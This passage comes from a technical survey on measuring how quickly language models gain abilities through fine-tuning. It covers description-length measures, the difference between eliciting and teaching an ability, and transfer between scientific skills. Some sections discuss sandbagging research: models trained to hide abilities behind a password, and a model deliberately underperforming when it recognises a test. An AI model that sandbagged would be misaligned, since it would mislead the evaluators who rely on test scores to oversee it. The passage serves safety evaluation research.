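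Counting training steps can favor either C or D, because the tester chooses how many examples each step covers. C finishes in 20 steps with batches of 100, while D takes 50 steps with batches of 10. Which one costs less money depends on where the examples come from. If an expert charges $5 per example, the data costs $10,000 for C and $2,500 for D, and the cost of a few minutes of chip time hardly matters. If the examples are free, the only cost is computing, and C is cheaper.

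Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same page can yield different token counts for two models, even though tokens look like a more uniform unit than examples. Loss per token has the same problem, so loss per complete answer, which avoids it, is better for comparing model families. Christoph and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all their models the same vocabulary.

*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, November 2026) shows a smaller version of this disagreement. Schröder fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to edit files in Vim, a text editor controlled with typed commands. Training on 1,100 records of one kind led to 42 passes in 1,200 examination attempts, while training on 3,359 records of another kind led to 22. The better set had less than a third as many records. Its advantage in training steps was smaller, 520 compared with 800,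 because the model saw each record in that set about twice as often. The tasks in that set were also harder, so the number of records can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers have also used the number of adjusted weights as a unit. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of a performance gap. This number is useful for measuring how small a change to the model is enough, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much the training would cost.

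### Loss as the length of a message

The area under a loss curve has a precise meaning in information theory. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the right answer a probability p, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for that answer. This is the same formula as the model's loss, so Alice can send a shorter message when the model predicts well.

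Without a model, the ten possible digits are equally likely, so sending one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Sending the answers for 60,000 images then takes 199,000 bits. A trained network would shorten the message, but Bob doesn't have one, and sending him a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits.

Prequential coding (from "predictive" and "sequential") avoids this problem. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Alice sends the first answer, encoded using the starting model's probabilities, and both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. She encodes the next answer using the updated model, and they repeat the process for the remaining answers. Bob ends up with all the answers and the trained model without Alice sending any weights.

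Blier and Ollivier sent the answers in blocks and retrained the model between blocks. The whole message took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length without a model. A variational code, which sends the weights explicitly at limited precision, took 22,200 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) later used both kinds of code to judge how easily a small network could learn from a larger model's representations.

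The length of the prequential message is

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where MDL stands for minimum description length and ℓᵢ is the loss on item i just before the model trains on it. Timing matters here, because a model may memorise an item once it has trained on it, and its loss on that item would then reveal little about what it had learned.

### Surplus and excess description length

Some of that total has nothing to do with learning. If the questions are ambiguous enough that even the best model loses half a bit on each, a thousand more of them add at least 500 bits however much the model knows. Whitney and colleagues therefore counted only the loss above a target, and called the result surplus description length (SDL):

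SDL(ε) = max(ℓ₁ − ε, 0) + max(ℓ₂ − ε, 0) + …

Strictly, each ℓ is an average over many possible training sets, and the sum continues until the curve falls below ε. If the data run out first, the sum is only a lower bound on the SDL. On the digits, with ε set to 0.1, raw pixels had about seven times the SDL of the photograph network and needed about nine times as many examples.

A tester with a few hundred examples may not know which targets are achievable. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replaced the fixed target with the loss that the model actually reached:

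EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here L_test is the finished model's average loss on test items it did not train on. Multiplied by n, it gives the number of bits the finished model would still need for n new items. Subtracting this from the sum gives the EDL, an estimate of the generalizable information the model has taken from its training data. Only the first pass through the data adds to the sum, since Bob has every answer after that. Further passes can still raise the EDL by lowering L_test.

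Suppose three models each train on four items, with these losses in bits:

| Model | Loss before each update | Sum | Final test loss | EDL | SDL for a target of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 2, 1.5, 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Q | 3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 − 3.2 = 2.3 | 2 |
| R | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 − 12 = 0 | more than 8 |

Q learned faster than P and has a lower EDL, but R has the lowest EDL of all because it learned nothing. A model that began with a loss of 0.8 and stayed there would also have an EDL of 0, because it had nothing left to learn. So a low EDL means fast learning only when the model has improved. Donoway and colleagues therefore treat a lower EDL as a sign that a model needed fewer examples only when the models compared have the same test performance. SDL correctly ranks R last, but only because someone chose the target beforehand.

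EDL is easier to interpret when divided by the total drop in loss. P's loss fell by 2 bits, so its ratio is 1.75. Q's fell by 2.2, so its ratio is about 1.05. P's summed loss is the same as if the model had stayed at its starting loss for 1.75 items and then dropped to its final loss. Q is close to the fastest possible learning, where the model learns everything from the first item. For R, both EDL and the drop in loss are 0, so the ratio is undefined and there is no learning speed to report.

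*Bits That Count* has since applied EDL to several model families and to tasks that include science questions, and found different patterns for elicitation and teaching. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same quantity, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as a quick estimate of how much learnable structure a dataset contains. They caution that a large value doesn't guarantee the structure will help with any particular other task. The same is true of EDL, so it can't replace a direct test of transfer from one science to another.

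The theory of EDL so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, where every item comes with an answer to encode. In reinforcement learning there may be no such answer, so a tester has to measure learning speed by the number of attempts, the amount of computing or the money spent.

### What can distort the measurement

A model that usually writes paragraphs gives a very low probability to answering with a bare letter. Its loss on each of the first few multiple-choice items might be 10 bits, when guessing among four options should give 2. After a handful of examples it learns to answer with a letter, and its loss drops sharply although it knows no more geology than before. EDL includes the bits from learning the format because the format carries over to new questions. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately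 first.

Another check is to shuffle the answers among the training questions. The model can't learn anything about the subject from random answers, so EDL should be close to zero. Any substantial EDL that remains probably comes from the model learning the format or which answers are more common. Training on mismatched answers can also make the model worse. Schröder trained one version of the Vim model on correct actions paired with the wrong requests, and it passed 9 attempts on new practice tasks, compared with 133 for the untrained model. It had apparently learned to ignore what the user asked for. EDL can be negative when this happens.

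The training procedure affects all of these measures. With a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the model improves slowly and its early losses stay high. A larger rate may reduce them or make training unstable. Researchers also mean different things by "the loss after i items". Blier and Ollivier retrained on everything sent so far, whereas Donoway and colleagues' version updates the model once per batch as the data arrive. Under the second procedure, a model that could have learned a lot from several passes over 50 examples gets only one pass before the next loss is added to the sum. EDL values from different procedures are not comparable.

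Testers can use identical settings for both models, but those settings may suit one model better. Tuning each model separately is fairer if both get the same number of tries and the tester counts the resources used in failed tries. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared two well-known methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, they found that the published experiments behind them had used different layers, LoRA ranks, learning rates, numbers of passes, harmful questions and judges. They advise starting from a capability goal, which suits cost to threshold because that measure already includes a target score.

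Coverage is a subtler problem. Donoway and colleagues analysed a simplified task with K equally common concepts, in which one example is enough to learn a concept and lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. After n examples the expected EDL is

EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], with u = n/K

With 100 kinds of mineral and Δ = 2, the full amount is 200 bits. After 50 examples, the training data has covered about 39 of the minerals, but the model's EDL is only about 18 bits. At 179 examples, EDL is about 107 bits and the average EDL per example reaches its peak. A tester who stopped at 50 examples would see little sign of how much more information there was to learn.

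Real subjects are less even than this, and rare material barely affects an average. If a model learns a rule that saves 3 bits on 2% of the questions, its average loss improves by only 0.06 bits. In Christoph and colleagues' results, the 360-million-weight Llama model recalled more of the less common facts than the 208-million-weight one (32.7% versus 29.1%) but fewer of the very common ones (85.4% versus 88.7%). A tester worried about a narrow skill therefore needs a test in which most questions require that skill.

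If the test questions were in a model's pretraining data, the model starts with a misleadingly good score and seems to need hardly any training. Testers usually keep their questions private to prevent this. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose prequential regret, a measure that needs no test set. It is calculated like EDL, except that it subtracts the finished model's loss on its own training items instead of its loss on new ones. In image-recognition experiments, regret correlated at above 0.9 with the generalization gap, the difference between how well a model does on its training data and on new data. Regret can warn a tester about memorisation, but it cannot show that a model has gained a skill. If model R memorised its four answers perfectly, its regret would be 12 bits and its EDL would still be 0.

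Too few checkpoints leave it uncertain how many examples a model needs to reach the target. If it fails after 100 examples and passes after 1,000, the number could be anywhere in between. Whitney and colleagues narrow the range by dividing it into several equal intervals, estimating the loss at the end of each, and repeating the search inside the interval where the loss crosses the target. Their method assumes that more data never makes the model worse, which isn't always true in fine-tuning, so it is safer to require that the model still meet the target at the next checkpoint.

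Chance also makes the crossing point uncertain. Donoway and colleagues estimate that the relative error in EDL per example shrinks only as 1/√n, so it is largest for the small datasets that matter most to acquisition speed. The test also adds error. When Schröder measured one fine-tuned model twice on the same Vim examination, it passed 25 of 400 attempts the first time and 30 the second. With 100 tasks, the examination could at best reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. If later rounds of training had carried over to the examination in the same proportion as the first round, they would have added between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Detecting even the largest of those gains would have required about 720 tasks.

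Schröder also wanted to know whether learning became more efficient from one round to the next, but could not establish that it did, partly because the runs had recorded only some of the resources they used. For a task of predicting what small programs print, the recorded chip time was 2.99 hours for a gain of 5.07 points in the first round and 11.90 hours for a gain of 0.28 points in the fourth. This apparent steep decline in efficiency is hard to interpret because the amount of training data doubled every round by design, and the fourth gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The Vim rounds had no record of resource use. Testers need to log these figures during training because nobody can reconstruct them with much confidence afterwards.

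### What a report of acquisition speed should state

For someone else to compare a result with their own, they need to know:

- the exact version of the model, with its score and loss before training;
- the target, the number of test questions, and whether the questions were public when the developer collected the pretraining data;
- the training method and settings, how many other settings the tester tried, and the rule for stopping;
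- how many different examples the model saw, how long they were, how many times it saw each one, and who or what wrote them;
- the amounts of training at which the tester measured the score, the number of repeat runs and how much they varied;
- chip type and hours, and the cost of data, with failed runs included;
- for EDL, which tokens counted towards the loss, the batch size, and whether the unit is bits or nats.

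Publishing the whole curve is better still, because readers can then apply their own target. A short summary for models A and B, the geology learners from earlier, might read: "On 500 unpublished four-choice questions, A rose from 25% to 60% after 200 expert-written examples (median of five runs, range 160 to 270), for $1,000 of data and $4 of computing. B had not reached 60% after 5,000 examples, the most we tried." The summary doesn't show that B needs 20,000 examples, but "more than 5,000" is correct and enough to tell the two models apart.

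For a hazardous skill, a report this complete would be close to a set of instructions. A developer would have to publish only the amount of fine-tuning and the result, and share the training details only with authorised assessors.

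## Bringing out a hidden ability and teaching a new one

A learning curve shows how much training a model needed, but not whether the training taught it anything new. Model A reached 60% on the geology questions after 200 examples. The fine-tuning was elicitation if the model already had most of the geology knowledge and the examples only got it to use that knowledge, and teaching if the model learned the geology from the examples.

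Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Elicitation gets a model to exhibit an ability it already possesses, while teaching gives it an ability it did not possess.

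Fine-tuning that brings out a hidden ability looks the same from outside as fine-tuning that teaches a new one, because both can raise a model's score from the same starting point. Testers can't rule out a hidden ability by trying many prompts first, because a prompt they didn't think of might have worked.

Bringing out a hidden ability can take far fewer examples than teaching a new one, and Donoway and colleagues explain why with two simplified cases. Suppose a model could respond to a question in 16 ways, such as answering it, rewording it or adding another question to the list. One worked example that fits only one of the 16 is enough to show which the user wants, and choosing among 16 takes four bits of information. To teach a new ability, the examples have to cover the whole subject. With the 100 kinds of mineral from the earlier example, it takes about 519 random draws on average to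 include every kind. So if outsiders can fine-tune a model, hiding an ability gives almost no protection against its use, while the protection from the model lacking it depends on how much training it takes to teach.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers rarely know whether a real model is hiding an ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models that they knew were hiding one. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticising faulty code, answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and a toy exercise in applying functions one after another.

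When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because its single-letter answers contain much less information than full solutions. Training on one subject also restored performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Reinforcement learning, which needs a grader but no demonstrations, was less reliable. It worked when the model imitating a weaker one still gave enough correct answers for training to reward. In mathematics, the weaker model was so poor that its imitator was seldom right, and reinforcement learning recovered less of the hidden ability.

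A lock added by fine-tuning, as in these experiments, may be easier to remove than one formed in pretraining. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small networks with 18 million weights. Networks locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning, but still only a little.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover by also training the model's internal activity to go wrong when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting still recovered the ability, but steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity) did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it. This is a good reason for testers with access to the weights to fine-tune as well as prompt.

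These studies show what happens when a model is known to have an ability, but they can't show how often models have abilities that nobody planted or noticed. The researchers had also just trained the ability into the model, which may have made it easier to bring out than one that arose without deliberate training.

### How small a change is enough

Testers can also detect elicitation by limiting how much of the model training can change. If they train only a few of the model's weights and the score still rises a lot, those weights can't have stored much new knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how far such restricted training closes the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold only as much information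 as 400 characters of plain text. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Across tasks, model families and sizes, the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights by reinforcement learning while adjusting only 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so adjusting 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the same gain. Their better-known result, 91% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, is harder to interpret because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

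A mathematics course can't fit in 208 bits, so nearly all of that ability must have been in the model already. Some of it may have been familiarity with the questions, since Morris and colleagues mention signs that Qwen models were pretrained on similar problems.

The training method also matters. When the same model learned GSM8K from worked solutions instead of rewards, training 13 numbers raised its score to only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions make the model absorb wording and other details that don't affect whether the answer is right. A tester who used only worked solutions might therefore conclude that a model had to be taught an ability it already had.

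A small change to a model can still take a lot of training. Finding those 13 numbers took 90,000 graded attempts, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes.

### Different patterns in the bits

*Bits That Count* distinguishes elicitation from teaching by how excess description length (EDL, the generalizable information a model takes from its training data) changes as the dataset grows. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, because the first few examples show the model what the task is and the rest add little. In teaching, it rises at first and falls only later, as with the 100 minerals. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from one example.

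The main advantage of this pattern is that a tester could use it without knowing what was in the pretraining data, but it is easy to misread with little data. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model which must learn both a new subject and a new answer format picks up the format first, so its EDL per example falls early, as in elicitation, before the rise that marks teaching.

Those patterns could also reflect some other difference between the tasks, such as difficulty. *Bits That Count* addresses this with controlled experiments that change what the model already knows but keep the task the same. Donoway and colleagues describe a case in which a model was first taught multiplication using an operator notation. The target task then needed about 10 to 100 times less information, and its pattern changed from the one seen in teaching to the one seen in elicitation. This is the best evidence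 that the patterns reflect prior knowledge.

### Three hard cases

That experiment also poses a problem for the definition. After the multiplication lessons, the model still had not learned the target task, so a test for the ability might well have shown that the model lacked it. Yet the model then learned the task with very little training, like a model that already had the ability and needed only a hint. A model can evidently lack a skill and still be able to learn it with very little training, and a tester who checks only whether the model has the skill will miss this.

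Training a model on a single fact it lacks looks like the clearest case of teaching. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the codes that a medical vocabulary assigns to 800 terms (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). The model gave 2.8% of the codes correctly before training and 71.9% after 20 passes through the data.

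Before training, they had also asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If it was right at least once, they counted the code as latent knowledge. The model learned these codes after 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. The latent codes it had produced in at least 10% of attempts took 1.0 pass, and the other latent codes took 3.4.

So the model lacked some of these facts more than others. A code takes 3.3 bits to encode if the model gives it a 10% probability, 6.6 bits at 1%, and 14.2 bits if the model chooses blindly among the vocabulary's 18,961 concepts. No point on this scale separates elicitation from teaching. Giving the model fifty attempts doesn't separate them either, because it would miss a code with a 1% probability about 60% of the time.

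The difference between facts and skills is that facts generalize much less. In a companion test on gene terms, a model trained on 400 codes got only 5.8% of 379 unseen codes right. One demonstration could unlock a whole hidden skill in the password experiments, but an arbitrary code has to be in the training data for the model to learn it.

The remaining case is a model that knows the relevant facts but can't combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models on made-up facts and then asked questions that required joining two of them, such as where a person's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly and answered well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Their loss on immediate answers also stayed at chance level throughout training. A tester who allowed only immediate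 answers would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability and were far from learning it.

Writing out the steps doesn't always help. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought models above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that required two skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar failure with chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model on these chains if its earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

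Other results are more favourable. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-weight model's from 58% to 78%. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its results are in tension with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had. The models' starting points may explain part of the disagreement, because training has plenty of successes to reinforce if a model already solves 40% of the combined problems, but none if it never solves them.

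Combining skills therefore seems to be a separate skill, which a model can lack even when it has all the component skills. It may also take little training to add, since two-part examples were enough to produce some success on longer chains. For a safety tester, good scores on all the component skills should count as a warning that the model may be close to doing the full task, even when it scores zero on that task.

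### A difference of kind or of degree

Some researchers hold that there is a sharp distinction between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one, and that pretraining determines where it lies. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a model that matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. It concludes that the model could already reason, that the examples taught it to write out its reasoning, and that later training can't bring out anything the model didn't gain in pretraining.

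This claim is true of elicitation by definition, but it is too strong as a limit on what later training can do. Most of the medical codes that the Llama model learned had never appeared in its 50 attempts, and in *Select and Improve* a little supervised training supplied something that reinforcement learning alone could not bring out. A dangerous ability can depend on facts, so the medical code result is relevant even if codes are facts and not capabilities.

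Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the line with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight adjustments, so the measure puts all these ways of adapting a model on one scale. C is small for a hidden ability that is easy to bring out and large for an ability the model lacks. The researchers looked for a principled value of C at which adaptation stops being superficial, but they found none and chose not to set a cutoff.

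Their measurements support that decision. Before adaptation, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) raised one of them, a model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many, and much longer programs scored hardly any higher. With a target of 70%, this ability would count as hidden, but with a target of 78%, one could reasonably say that part of it had to be taught.

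The quantity also changes over a model's life. For the 7-billion-weight version, reaching its best GSM8K score from the pretrained weights took about 5 million bits. After the developer's own post-training (the fine-tuning a model gets before release), programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave almost no improvement in the score. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. Still, once one party has taught a model an ability, the next can bring it out with a short program, so a tester needs to examine the exact version that people will get.

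These figures are all upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They also leave out the work of finding the program, just as the count of 13 numbers leaves out the work of finding those numbers.

The evidence suggests that bringing out a hidden ability and teaching a new one differ mainly in how much training they take, and most of the interesting cases fall in between. One practical difference is that teaching requires somebody who has the missing knowledge or can recognise it, because the training data or the grader has to contain what the model lacks. Bringing out a hidden ability requires only enough examples to show what is wanted, and these can sometimes be few, narrow or slightly wrong.

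### When a fine-tuned score is an upper bound

Because fine-tuning usually brings out abilities a model already has, testers often treat the fine-tuned score as the most the model can do. How accurate this is depends on who might use the model. If it stays on the developer's machines and users can only prompt it, the score is normally a cautious estimate of what they can get it to do, since the training may have taught the model something extra. If people can download the model, the score is an upper limit only for those with no more data, computing power and skill than the testers had, because people with more resources could teach it more.

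Even within the testers' budget, the bound fails if the training itself limits the model's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model. The locked models ended up better than Llama but often well below their hidden ability, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. They note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. Training on answers from human experts would cause the same problem once a model's hidden ability exceeded theirs.

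Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can also fail to bring out all of a hidden ability. When the task was criticising code, fine-tuning on good reference answers never reached the performance that the password unlocked, probably because the model couldn't imitate those answers closely. Training on the strong model's own answers did reach it, but someone testing a real model wouldn't have such answers.

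The training questions must also resemble the test. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other subjects was a poor way to unlock the locked ones. A flat learning curve is reassuring only if the examples cover most of the subject.

All of this assumes that the model learns as much as it can from the training. If it learns less, the score will understate its ability, however good the data are. The cause may be an ordinary mistake, such as a badly chosen learning rate. A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability.

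Reinforcement learning is more exposed to this than supervised fine-tuning. It can only strengthen what the model tries, so if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing good to reinforce. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data supplies the good answers, and the loss rises whenever the model fails to predict them, which pushes the weights towards doing the task properly. That pressure is weak if the model underperforms only on one rare, sensitive kind of question, because such questions barely affect the average loss.

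The password experiments are moderately reassuring, since ordinary fine-tuning on little data removed underperformance that had been trained into the models. But those models followed a simple rule and did not resist the training. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally arising underperformance could depend on context in more complicated ways, and that a real model might explore too little for reinforcement learning to find the hidden ability.

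Testers can make the assumption easier to believe by locking a harmless ability in a copy of the model and checking that their procedure recovers it, by using demonstrations and rewards together, and by investigating any subject that the model learns far more slowly than comparable models do. The check with a locked copy works only because the testers know how well the model did before they locked it. They have no such baseline for an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

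## When one scientific skill is close to another

An adjacent competency is a skill that fine-tuning did not target but that shares knowledge or methods with one the model has. Safety testers need to know which skills are adjacent because they can test a harmless skill in place of a hazardous one only if the two are close. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose may also improve a skill that nobody meant to improve. Testers can judge closeness by academic field, by how similar the data look, or by measuring whether training on one skill improves the other, but these criteria often give different answers.

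### Field, resemblance and measured transfer

Academic field is the easiest criterion to apply, but it is a poor guide to which skills are similar for a model. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of generated problems at a time. Training on games raised its score on an unpractised game from 0% to only 3.3%, but raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Judging by field, one would have expected the unpractised game to improve more than algebra, though that game may just have been very hard.

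*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) reports hardly any transfer within one field, planning. It covers nine domains, such as stacking blocks and moving things by ferry, where the task is to predict the result of an action. A model trained on eight of them reached 9.2% accuracy on the ninth, compared with 4.2% without training. The only notable transfer between two domains was from Ferry to Logistics, at 22.3%. The researchers attribute this to shared transport vocabulary, which would make similar wording a better guide to transfer here than a shared field.

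Similar wording can also be a misleading sign that two skills are close. Researchers often compare subjects using text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and treat subjects with nearby embeddings as similar. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked subjects by their embedding distance from mathematics, then trained a model with 7 billion weights on a single mathematics problem. With one prealgebra problem, its physics score rose from 4.4% to 17.4% and its biology score from 5.1% to 51.7%, although physics uses far more mathematics than biology does. Training on the best single problems also beat training on a full set of mathematics problems, by an average of 7.7 points in the half of subjects most similar to mathematics and 14.5 points in the other half.

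Putting a mathematics problem in the prompt, without training the model on it, raised the model's biology score to 40.3%. A mathematics problem can't teach biology, so the model already knew much of the biology and mainly needed a cue about how to answer. This effect, called elicitation, makes mathematics and biology look closer than they are.

Measured transfer is still the criterion that matters for acquisition speed, because it reflects what training does to a model. However, it requires training a model, and the result may hold only for that model and training method.

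### Transfer in points and in data

A transfer matrix is a table with a row for each skill used in training and a column for each skill tested. The entry in row i and column j is

T(i, j) = score on j after training on i − score on j before training

The diagonal entries, where i and j are the same, show the effect of training on a skill directly. The other entries show transfer, which can be negative. T(i, j) need not equal T(j, i). In Stojanovski and colleagues' matrix, training on algorithms raised the algebra score by 29.1 points, while training on algebra raised the algorithms score by 7.2. Points are harder to gain on some tests than on others, so it helps to divide each entry by the diagonal entry in its column. The result is the gain from training on the other skill as a fraction of the gain from direct training.

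A gain in points doesn't show how much training the transfer would save. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of measuring transfer in units of data. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They defined "effective data transferred" as the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the pretrained one.

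In their example, a model with 40 million weights had pretraining on text and then fine-tuning on 300,000 characters of Python, perhaps a hundred printed pages. A model of the same size without pretraining would have needed about a thousand times as much Python to reach the same loss, or roughly 100,000 pages. For small fine-tuning datasets, the results fitted

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of fine-tuning data and N the number of weights. Going from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as many weights therefore made the same pretraining worth 2.4 times as much Python. Ten times as much fine-tuning data raised D_T by only half, so pretraining helps most, relative to the data supplied, when there is little of it.

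Hernandez and colleagues suggest α as a measure of how close one kind of data is to another, with smaller values meaning closer. They call it directed because the distance from English to Python need not equal the distance from Python to English. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096. Yet the effective data before any fine-tuning rose only about tenfold, less than they had expected from languages so similar to Python. They did not test other targets or reinforcement learning, and they warn that other pairs might not follow a power law.

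*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula, which it fits to a model with 2.8 billion weights:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the lowest achievable loss. The transfer gap, G, is the part of the bracket that more pretraining can't reduce. With unlimited pretraining, getting within ε of E takes f = (G/ε)^(1/β) of fine-tuning data. If β were 0.5, a target with twice the transfer gap would need four times the fine-tuning data.

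The same idea applies at the scale of a safety test. Suppose model A needs 200 geology examples to reach 60%, but only 120 if it first trains on 500 chemistry examples. The chemistry examples then replaced 80 geology examples, or about one geology example for every six chemistry examples. This number would be more useful to a safety tester than a gain in score, but the reinforcement learning studies described below report only scores.

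### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a full matrix for four subjects in *When Domains Interact*. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights that had only been pretrained, using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one subject. The science problems were multiple-choice. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and the puzzles came in 36 types. Each run made 15 passes through the problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of about 600,000 graded attempts.

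The tests were MATH500 for mathematics, GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four choices) for science, and unused problems for logic and puzzles. The table gives the change in points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
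| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on science improved mathematics 81% as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics improved science only 33% as much as training on science did, a smaller gain than logic or puzzle training produced. Almost any training improved mathematics, but logic and puzzles improved substantially only with training on their own problems.

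Yang and colleagues then trained models on two subjects in succession.

| Training | Mathematics score (%) | Science score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The tested subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

These scores aren't comparable with the ones behind the matrix, where the model trained on mathematics scored 66.3% on the same test. Within the second table, though, training order has a large effect. Models' tendency to forget earlier training can't fully explain this, because training on logic or puzzles after science lowered the science score by only 0.8 points. Training on science first also left the model worse at mathematics than training on mathematics alone.

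The pattern held with a third subject. The science score ended between 35.9% and 39.4% in the six orders with mathematics before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% in the six with science first. Mixing the three subjects in a single run avoided the problem and gave the best science scores, 40.0% and 41.6%. The 2.5-point benefit of doing mathematics first is less certain. If the test was the usual 198-question version of GPQA, as seems likely from the scores, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

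A more serious weakness of the science results is that most or all of the 27.3-point gain on GPQA could have come from learning how to answer, with little new science. The untrained model scored about 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could accept. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36.9% for the same untrained model with five examples in the prompt, and *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) reports 30.8%. Yang and colleagues' model also scored 36.9% after training on 5,000 science problems.

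The same doubt applies to the order effect. A model that was trained on mathematics last and scored 25.4% may have lost some of its scientific skill, or it may have gone back to giving answers that didn't name one of the four choices. Counting the valid answers and scoring them separately would help to distinguish the two. Until then, the experiment is good evidence that training order affects test scores, but it tells us little about how close mathematics is to science.

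### Other models and training methods

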